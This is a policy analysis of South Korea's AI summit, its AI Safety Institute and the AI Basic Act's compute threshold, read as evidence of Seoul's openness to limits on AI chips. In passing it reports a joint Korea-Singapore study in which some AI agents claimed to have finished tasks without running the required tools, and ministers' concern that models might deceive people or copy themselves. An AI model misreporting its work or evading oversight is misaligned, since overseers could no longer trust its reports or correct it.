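# South Korea's AI summit, safety institute and AI Basic Act as evidence of its openness to limits on AI chips

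## Rules on models, rules on chips, and how to read a government's intentions

South Korea is one of the main producers of the memory that goes into AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. In May 2024 it co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and that November it opened a state AI Safety Institute. Its framework law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts safety duties on the developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. Some researchers who fear where AI development is heading want governments to go further and limit the chips themselves. Korea's consent would matter to any such plan, and its record on models could be read as evidence that it might consent. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely a rule about models resembles a rule about chips.

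### A quantity and a speed

Training a model means running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs improve. This is done through arithmetic, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer must perform to do it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of a machine's speed, in operations per second.

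Heim and Koessler's example uses the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator that can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s), or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. To reach the Korean rule's figure of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need some 530,000 A100s for a week or about 10,000 for a year, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at their rated speed. The rule's figure measures the total computation that went into a model, not the speed of the chips, which is measured in FLOP/s.

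Several English accounts of the Korean law confuse a total amount of computation with a rate. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second and adds a footnote explaining the unit as a measure of a processor's power. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* also uses "per second". The Asia Business Daily correctly describes a cumulative total but then spells out the abbreviation as a rate. The mistake is easy to make because some writers use the small "s" in "FLOPs" for a plural and others for "per second". Heim and Koessler recommend plain "FLOP" for the quantity.

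The Korean test is based on the total computation used to train a model. The draft Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the law's details, refers to "cumulative computation used for learning", as translated in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* ("AI Framework Act" is another English name for the AI Basic Act). The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, interprets the test the same way, as does BSA, a software industry association, in its Korean-language comments.

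The mistaken version would make the rule meaningless, because a machine that performed 10^26 operations a second would need about 320 billion A100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The mistake also makes a rule about models look like a rule about chips, so a reader could conclude that Seoul has already started to regulate hardware.

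The United States once had such a rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models and a separate one for computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the cluster rule applied to clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 320,000 A100s at their rated speed. Companies had to report these clusters but could still build more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

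### What three kinds of rule would cost a chip-making country

The rule that costs a chip-exporting country least is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Developers above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter because training compute is easy to calculate, a regulator can have an estimate before training starts, and a developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. They also call training compute a crude proxy for risk, and would generally base the required precautions on closer evaluation of the model. A threshold hardly affects chip sales, since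 developers pay for tests and paperwork but keep buying accelerators.

A ceiling on training compute would ban runs above a set size, whereas a threshold like South Korea's only brings them to a regulator's attention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a hundredth of South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimates the paper uses.

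To enforce such a ceiling, Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing accelerators, track new ones as they leave the factory, and ban any concentration above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. A country that makes chips or their parts would lose the orders that come from ever larger training runs but keep those from companies that only run existing models. The size of its loss would depend on the split between training and use, which nobody can determine in advance. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. That will still appeared to be lacking in September 2026. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development, and that the executive who had proposed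 one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable.

A chip output limit caps how many AI accelerators, or parts for them, manufacturers may produce in a period. It costs producers the most because they may not make chips beyond the limit at all, whereas under a training ceiling they can look for other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found that two include caps on chip production.

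No government appears to have adopted one. Ansari's survey of April 2026 covers model thresholds, reporting rules and export controls, and it describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Later American measures have not changed this. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Suppliers also need permission to sell to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

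These are export controls, rules on who may receive a product. A supplier that cannot get a licence for a data centre in Malaysia can sell the same chips in Texas, and as long as demand exceeds supply, the factory makes as many as before. Even people who want AI to slow down distinguish between restricting who receives chips and limiting how many are made. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of December 2026, describes a camp that favours speed limits on frontier development and also wants tighter controls on China, because it believes the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows as well. In the tougher of Rhodium's two scenarios, strict enforcement doubles the gap between American and Chinese computing capacity in 2027, from six times to twelve. That scenario's measures cover smuggling, remote access and export licences, and none of them caps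 how many chips American companies may order.

The existing policy closest to an output limit is the American restriction on chipmaking equipment for China, which Ansari notes extends to the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. It probably limits how many advanced chips Chinese factories make, but it sets no quantity, and the United States aims it at a rival's industry. It would be much harder for a government to cap the output of its own exporters.

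### Why a limit on accelerators would reach Korea

An accelerator is a package of several chips. The processor in the middle does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, and each stack is made of thin memory chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon. HBM holds the model's parameters and intermediate results, and it is valuable because the processor can access them quickly.

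The A100 shows why memory speed matters. Its 80-gigabyte version can move about 2 trillion bytes a second between memory and processor, and the processor can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so it must perform around 150 operations for every byte it receives to stay busy. Large training jobs can often do this because they use each parameter on many pieces of data at once, but generating text for a single user usually can't. A standard language model has to read through its parameters again for every new word or word fragment. If they fill all 80 gigabytes, the chip can do this at most about 25 times a second, however fast its processor is. Ordinary memory has fewer connections and a longer path to the processor, so it would make text generation much slower.

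Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Only three companies make HBM, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. Each accelerator design uses a fixed number of HBM stacks, so a ceiling that halved the number of accelerators would halve or nearly halve orders for stacks, even if the rule mentioned only processors and South Korea had not signed it.

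Two things could soften the loss, though Korean firms would still care about the ceiling. If the rule limited the number of chips, designers would have a reason to put more memory on each one. Memory makers can also switch some capacity back to ordinary memory for phones and servers, and sell it at the going price.

Korea would have leverage over a limit on AI chips as well as exposure to it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they had to, because so few plants make the processors, packages, memory and lithography machines. HBM is one of these bottlenecks, so Seoul could help enforce an output limit or make enforcement much harder. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out commercial and sovereignty objections, which a Korean government would be most likely to raise.

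### How much an act reveals

Governments seldom say what they would accept in a negotiation that hasn't started, so outsiders have to infer it from what governments do. A signal is an observable act that is more likely if a government has a certain disposition than if it does not. If the act is equally likely either way, it isn't evidence of that disposition, even if it is welcome for other reasons.

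How much an act reveals about a government's intentions depends largely on how burdensome it is and who bears the burden. Signing a declaration commits a government to very little, so even governments that don't mean it will sign. A government opposed to chip limits would be far less willing to pass a law that took sales away from SK Hynix. But a burdensome law can still reveal little if the burden falls on others. Duties on the developers of enormous models may be hard on those developers, some of them foreign, while Korea's memory makers lose nothing. And if an ally leaves Seoul little choice about a restriction, compliance may cost Korean firms a good deal and still be better evidence of the ally's influence than of Seoul's own preferences.

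A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before looking at the AI Basic Act, an observer puts the chance that Seoul is open to a chip output limit at 10%. Suppose also that Seoul has a 90% chance of passing a compute threshold for models if it is open to such a limit, and a 70% chance if it is not. The 70% is high because a government has many other reasons to pass one, such as reassuring voters, keeping in step with Europe and having a say in international rules. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the figures work out as follows.

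| Invented example | Passes a model threshold | Does not pass one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to an output limit | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not open to an output limit | 630 | 270 | 900 |

Seoul did pass a threshold, so only the 720 cases in the first column remain, and in 90 of them it is open to an output limit:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

The law raises the observer's estimate from 10% to 12.5%. If a government closed to output limits had only a 10% chance of passing the law, perhaps because the law hurt its own chip makers, 90 of the 900 closed cases would pass it, the same number as the open cases. With the prior and the 90% unchanged, the estimate would then be 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. Most of the disagreement about what Korea's record proves is about how likely a government with no intention of limiting chips would have been to do the same thing.

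With the same invented figures, refusal would have been more informative than acceptance. If Seoul had declined to pass even a model threshold, the estimate would have dropped from 10% to under 4%. Three independent acts, each as weak a signal as the law in the first calculation, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 19%. But the summit, the institute and the law are unlikely to be independent. If all three grew out of one wish to be a leading AI power, they are closer to one signal than to three.

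The evidence on Seoul's openness to chip limits consists of its diplomatic texts and institutions, the AI Basic Act and the ministry's conduct under it, its leaders' statements, its economic interest in memory chips, its behaviour when other governments restricted chips, and the record of other governments that have compute thresholds. Judged by what a policy costs and who pays, its behaviour under earlier chip restrictions deserves particular attention, because Korean firms' sales were at stake.

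## The 2024 Seoul summit and the AI Safety Institute

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Heads of government met on the first day and ministers on the second. Governments issued three texts at the summit, and AI companies made a set of promises. Korea opened its own AI Safety Institute that November. If the Korean government was considering limits on hardware in 2024, these texts or the institute's work should show some sign of it.

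### What the governments signed

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reprints the three government texts with their signatories. On 21 May, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement.

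China attended but didn't sign. According to the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials, academics and companies came in person, and China took part in the second day's discussions. The signatories include Korea, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all help make advanced chips or the machines for them, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. A plan to limit chip output would need Taiwan, so the summit would have lacked a necessary participant even if hardware had been on its agenda.

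Most of the Declaration is general. The leaders describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", favour risk-based rules that work across borders, and support the creation of AI safety institutes. In the Statement of Intent they plan to make their testing methods compatible, share information about models, build evaluations jointly where appropriate, and form an international network for safety science.

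The Ministerial Statement is more specific about the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ministers recognised that these models could help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that they might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

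A search for "compute", "chip" and "semiconductor" in these texts and in the company commitments turns up one match.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Wording on compute or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | None, apart from a wish for environmentally sustainable technology and infrastructure |
| Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same | None, apart from "shared technical resources" for safety science |
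| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies and research organisations | None |
| Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | "Low-power AI chips" and environmentally friendly data centres |

The only mention of chips comes in a paragraph on sustainability, where ministers encourage companies to use efficient models, chips and data centres because of the energy that AI consumes. Chip makers have no reason to object, since a chip that does the same work on less electricity is a better product, and a customer short of power can install more of them. Lee Jong-ho, then Korea's science minister, treated the subject in much this way in the UK government's release, where he promised to share Korea's "successful cases of low-power AI chips" with other countries to ease the strain that AI puts on energy and the environment.

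Another paragraph of the Ministerial Statement leans towards more computing. Ministers commit to easier access to "AI-related resources" for small firms, universities and individuals. They don't define the phrase, but it probably includes computing power, since that is what those groups most often can't afford.

The summit text doesn't mention hardware, but 27 governments had to approve it, and any one of them could have kept out a line it strongly disliked. An outsider therefore can't tell from the text whether Korea would have opposed such a line, and the summit isn't evidence that Korea proposed one.

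### Thresholds that the companies set for themselves

The AI Basic Act and the Seoul texts both contain thresholds, but of different kinds. The Act's threshold is an amount of training compute, while the company promises in the Seoul texts use levels of danger that each company chooses for itself.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI policy documents, gives the procedure. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explains how it chose that threshold, and checks how close its models are to it. It may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The list does not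 mention training compute, though "other relevant factors" could include it.

Suppose a company sets a threshold that none of its models may give a chemistry student a working route to a nerve agent. It finds in testing that a new model does give one, so it trains the model to refuse, adds filters, and tests again. If the model now withholds the route even from determined users, it is back under the threshold, although the compute used to make it has hardly changed. Two models of the same size could fall on opposite sides of this threshold, so a government could not use it to work out how many chips the world should make.

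Governments have a modest role in the process. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit and to keep the public informed about how they carried them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to an unreasonable degree.

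One clause in the companies' commitments goes further than anything the governments signed. Each company promises that, "in the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds. The British and Korean governments announced the commitments jointly, so Seoul has publicly associated itself with the idea that a developer should sometimes stop. The clause is probably the most encouraging text from the summit for anyone hoping that Korea might accept limits on AI. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has exceeded them. The clause also applies only to individual models, so a company that stops work on one can keep buying accelerators for the next.

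### Naver and Samsung

Two of the sixteen signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean. Naver runs the country's best-known search portal and trains its own language models. Samsung's signature could mislead readers because the company also makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI accelerators.

Samsung signed as a developer of models. The commitments cover the development and deployment of frontier AI, and a closing note specifies that "AI models or systems" refers only to frontier ones. No clause deals with components, or with what a supplier should do if a customer builds something dangerous. If Samsung abandoned one of its own models as too risky, its memory plants could keep running as before. SK Hynix, the other Korean HBM maker, was not among the original signatories, and neither were Micron, TSMC and Nvidia. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the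 UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Naver kept its promise at least to the extent of publishing a policy. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, includes Naver's AI Safety Framework among the policies companies published after the summit.

On the second day, technology companies made a separate pledge, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), in which they acknowledge their role in "fostering the AI industry ecosystem" and creating new value with AI. Fourteen Korean and foreign companies took part, according to 유, 노 and colleagues (2024) in *Global AI Safety Institutes*, a report for Korea's state software policy institute. As they summarise it, the companies would take account of feedback from safety institutes, keep investing in advanced AI and help small firms grow.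 The promise to keep investing is compatible with a promise to stop in extreme cases, as long as everyone expects those cases to be rare.

### Why Seoul wanted to be host, and what Lee kept

President Yoon Suk Yeol named safety as one of three aims for the summit. Beforehand, he and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published an article calling for "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", as Ramage (2024) describes in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In his speech to the leaders, Yoon spoke of reducing AI's negative effects and preventing damage to democracy. The Korea Times (2024) noted that innovation and inclusion had not been goals of the Bletchley summit. Korea therefore helped to widen the agenda beyond safety to include growth and access.

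유 and colleagues, writing four months after the summit, make the industrial motive clearer. They treat safety as a condition for the AI industry's continued growth and want rules that don't shrink the industry. They also point out that Britain, the United States and Japan already had safety institutes and were starting to work together on testing and standards. That gives an exporting country a practical reason to join, because its products are less likely to fail tests it helped to write.

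One passage in their report comes closer to addressing hardware than the summit texts do. They argue that because semiconductor makers, cloud companies, AI platforms and their customers belong to one value chain, the whole industry has to respond to AI's risks, and no single firm can do it alone. They thus see chip makers as part of the problem, but they use this to argue for state safety policy and cooperation between countries, which falls far short of a ceiling on production.

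Yoon lost office in 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, succeeded him that June. The safety institute remained, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, still led it in June 2026. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly had passed under Yoon, took effect under Lee. The Act's articles, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists as amended in January 2026, still include Article 12, on the AI Safety Institute. Judging by their numbering, the articles added later concern support for research institutes and for the cost of using AI products. Under Lee, legislators therefore kept the Act's safety provisions and added to those that promote AI.

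Korea also continued to bring countries together on AI. Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. That autumn Korea hosted the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, whose leaders adopted an initiative on AI. The tone of this diplomacy has shifted towards growth. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) describes the "San Francisco AI Declaration" that Lee gave in July 2026, in which Korea would show other countries how to bring AI into industry and daily life based on human-centred values. One of the three parts of Lee's plan is to make Korea irreplaceable in the AI supply chain through its memory chips. Korea will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2028, and Lee has already argued that AI must give every nation a fair opportunity.

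Haggard and Ramage both write for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a Korean state research institute, so one would expect them to be generous about Seoul's leadership on safety. Haggard does praise Korea's law and its record as a host, but he describes Lee's vision as more AI and more chips, which is more telling given his affiliation.

### A small institute with growing contacts

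Korea pledged at the summit to form a safety institute and opened it on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the science ministry. At the opening, the safety institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", as The Asia Business Daily reports in *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. He also promised that Korean AI companies would face no obstacles abroad. In the same newspaper's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, he speaks of helping domestic companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness.

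Lee of the Stimson Center points out that the institute was already running when the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, its legal basis, in December 2024. The Act calls for an institute to research and analyse AI safety risks and to work with others on them.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The British institute had about 130 at the time. The gap has not closed. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 only six people at the Korean institute did technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and that its budget and computing resources were also well short of those in Britain, the United States and Japan.

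According to Haggard, the 2027 budget that the cabinet approved on 1 September raises the ministry's AI spending by 84%, to 9.4 trillion won (about $6.3 billion). Funding for AI safety technology doubles to 15.2 billion won, about 0.16% of that total. In *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, Nam (2026) reports that the government also wants to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators, for a state-backed model that can compete with leading Chinese ones. At that price per chip, the safety budget would buy about 39. The National Assembly may still change the safety figure, and testing is much cheaper than training, so the two sums would differ anyway. Still, a government trying to buy thousands of accelerators has its own reason to dislike a cap on their production, apart from what Korean firms earn by supplying memory for them.

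The institute has wider contacts than the size of its staff would suggest. It represents Korea in the international network of safety institutes, which grew out of the plans in the Statement of Intent. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members and the United States as chair. In Korea, the institute leads a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, and runs a task force on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

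The AI Safety Institute's links with foreign developers grew in 2026. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) describes agreements with three of them. In April, the ministry signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind under which the institute will discuss safety frameworks and test methods. On 17 June, the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses and to test models jointly with Korean-language data. The next day, the ministry reached an agreement with Anthropic that covers tests of autonomous agents and the exchange of information on cyber threats. Korea was the fourth country to make such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

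### What the institute has tested

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but for a long time outsiders could learn very little about the results. The list it published in May 2026 includes the models' names and the kinds of test, but no scores. 이 reports that people in the industry attribute this caution to embarrassment. Full results would have shown how Korean models compared with those of the large foreign companies, and some of the Korean models come from a programme that the science ministry leads. The institute is under the same ministry, so the suspicion is understandable, but it is unconfirmed.

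The main exception was Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kanana had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, as MLex reports in *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kanana would fare against the best models of its own time.

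A joint study with Singapore's safety institute, which the Korean institute published in June 2026, is more substantial. The two institutes tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. They found that agents could look up, pass on or disclose such data through misjudgement, with no attacker involved, and that agents that were good at a task did not necessarily handle data carefully. Some agents also reported that they had finished a job when they had not run the tools it required. The report identifies the models only by letter. Kim has said that future reports will contain as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, and that some names may be withheld at a company's request.

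All 42 evaluations came after the models' release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that the institute had never tested a model before its launch, and that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving one early. Five companies were giving the American government's testing centre access to their models before launch. Before a new OpenAI model was released, the British institute had tested it on a simulated company network, and in two of ten attempts the model completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The ministry replied that very few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, which is a fair point about openness but doesn't address when the tests take place. The ministry would not say whether it planned a system like the American one.

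Other parts of the Korean state have had early access to restricted foreign models, but foreigners control the terms. In May 2026 OpenAI offered Korean agencies its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push*. On 3 June the science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Straits Times's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Less than two weeks later Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its most advanced models, on the orders of the US government. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports calls for Korea to respond by developing its own model and using its position in the chip supply chain. On that argument, Korea can use its memory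 chips as leverage to get access to AI. A country that thinks this way would be unlikely to give up memory production for nothing, but it might consider a limit if it were offered enough in return.

### What the institute cannot demand

There is no sign that the institute can compel a company to hand over a model or information about one. Its promise to publish has an exception for companies that refuse, and it works with foreign developers under memoranda. The Act covers fact-finding investigations in a separate article, Article 40. The ministry enforces the Act, so the ministry, if anyone, would act against a developer that refused to work with the institute.

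The institute is also badly placed to measure training compute. A tester who puts questions to a finished model can learn whether it gives dangerous answers, but not how many operations went into training it. For that one needs the developer's records of how many chips ran, for how long and at what share of their rated speed. Without them, a common approximation for a standard language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

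where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the Korean rule, after about 17 trillion tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose developer has published it in full, but the number of tokens usually has to come from the developer.

The institute is familiar with training compute. *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written on its behalf by Choi, Song and colleagues, explains the European Union's rules to Korean companies and includes an annex on training compute. The guide is meant to spare those companies legal uncertainty and delays when they enter the European market. The annex helps companies calculate training compute themselves.

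The institute's work is even further removed from hardware. Haggard's account of its duties covers the international network, the consortium and the weapons task force, and its published tests concern how models behave. Enforcing an output limit would require inspectors to enter memory plants, count the HBM stacks leaving them and check the count against the makers' sales records. Korea's trade and customs officials would be more natural candidates for that job than six evaluators at a research institute.

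### What a host puts at stake

The summit and the institute are good evidence of a lasting interest in safety science. Korea promised an institute in May 2024 and had one by November. It has kept the institute through a change of president and governing party, and is now doubling the safety budget. If the effort had been Yoon's personal project, Lee could have let it lapse with little political damage.

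The summit and the institute are much weaker evidence about chips, because a government that would never accept an output limit had almost as much reason to do the same things. Samsung and SK Hynix lost no orders because of either. Britain, the United States and Japan all set up safety institutes before Korea did, and few people would take the American one as a sign that Washington was ready to cap Nvidia's production.

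There is also a reasonable case that the summit and the institute show some openness to limits on chips. Korea staked more of its reputation as host than an ordinary signatory did. The declaration is named after its capital, and its ministers publicly agreed that advanced AI might escape human control, the same fear that motivates people who want limits on chips. The government might therefore find it embarrassing to reject every serious remedy, and the officials who now work with foreign safety institutes may come to press for stronger ones. Korea also set up its own institute promptly, which suggests that it takes its promises in this field seriously.

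However, a government's reputation suffers mainly when it breaks promises it has made. Critics could quote the Seoul texts against Korea if it closed its institute or left the network, but if it refused limits on its memory production, they could quote only a recommendation of low-power chips. Hosting the summit probably makes it harder for Korea to skip a future conference on hardware limits. That has some value, since talks without a main producer of HBM would achieve little, but Korea could still attend and refuse to accept limits.

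## What the AI Basic Act requires of large models

Unlike the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul, the AI Basic Act is binding. Article 32 puts safety duties on companies based on how much computing went into training a model. The Act's other duties depend on what an AI system does or who uses it, so any argument that the law shows openness to limits on chips has to rest mainly on Article 32.

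### From nineteen bills to one law

A general AI bill first came before the National Assembly in 2021 and progressed slowly. After the April 2024 election, members of the new Assembly introduced their own bills, and in November a subcommittee merged them into one. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing from a Seoul law firm, lists 19 of the original bills, with five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both jointly. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives 19, while Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* has 20. The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

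The law had sponsors from rival parties, which probably helped it survive the change of president in 2025. The broad support may also reflect how much the bill offered industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), opens with a summary of the law. The summary includes support for research, training data and AI data centres, followed by rules to build trust in high-impact and generative AI, but doesn't mention large models.

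### Three classes of AI

The Act puts its main duties on three classes of AI, which can overlap.

| Class | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (Article 31) | It produces text, sound, images, video or similar output | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, label the output, and make deepfakes easy to recognise |
| High-impact AI (Articles 31 and 33 to 35) | It could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in a listed field such as energy, health care, hiring, lending or pupil assessment | Check beforehand whether the system belongs here, tell users, manage risks, explain results, keep a human in charge, and try to assess effects on rights |
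| High-performance AI (Article 32) | Its training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, and it meets further conditions on technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents, and report to the ministry |

A hospital's diagnostic program can be high-impact AI even if its developer trained it on a few chips. A very large chatbot is generative AI, may also be high-performance AI, and becomes high-impact AI if a bank uses it to decide on loans. As Lee of the Stimson Center points out, a system that is both very large and used for a sensitive purpose comes under two sets of safety rules.

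### How a model comes under Article 32

Article 32 contains no number. It applies above a level of cumulative training compute that the government sets by presidential decree, so the government can raise or lower that level without asking the Assembly for a new law. The Enforcement Decree supplies the figure in its Article 24. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a model has to meet all of these conditions:

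- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's basic rights.

The software association BSA (2026) describes the risk condition a little more widely, so that it also covers life and physical safety.

The conditions on technology and risk can only exclude models from the class. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside it even if tests show that the model can help someone build a weapon. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may also be excluded, either from the start or later, if its technology is no longer among the most advanced. Neither condition is numerical, so the ministry has considerable discretion in applying them.

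An earlier draft of the decree, from September 2025, left even more to the science minister. According to Chambers and Partners (2025), a model had to reach 10^26 FLOP and also meet criteria that the minister would publish later, taking technical progress and risk into account. The final decree itself includes conditions on both technical progress and risk.

The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, however, reports in *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* that Presidential Decree No. 36053, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, leaves out the draft's provisions on safety, transparency and enforcement, and only sets commencement dates and reorganises the National AI Strategy Committee. If that were true, Article 32 would have taken effect without a threshold and would apply to nobody.

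The tracker is almost certainly wrong. Every clause it cites comes from the supplementary provisions, the transitional rules at the end of a Korean decree, so its compilers probably mistook those provisions for the whole decree. Shin & Kim cite the decree in force article by article, and it still contains the draft's articles on transparency, safety and domestic representatives, each numbered one higher. The International Trade Administration lists the same three conditions for large models. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* calls the final decree more detailed than the draft of November 2025, and MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* had reported that the government would keep that draft largely unchanged.

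The government amended the decree in July 2026. The changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public procurement, groups vulnerable to AI and support for start-ups. BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 in August.

### Why the ministry chose 10^26

The Ministry of Science and ICT explained its choice in a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It said it had considered advances in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, and gave the American figure of 10^26 as an example. An attachment mentions California's law on frontier AI, which uses the same figure, and the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25. The federal order containing the American figure was no longer in force by then, so California's law was the remaining American precedent.

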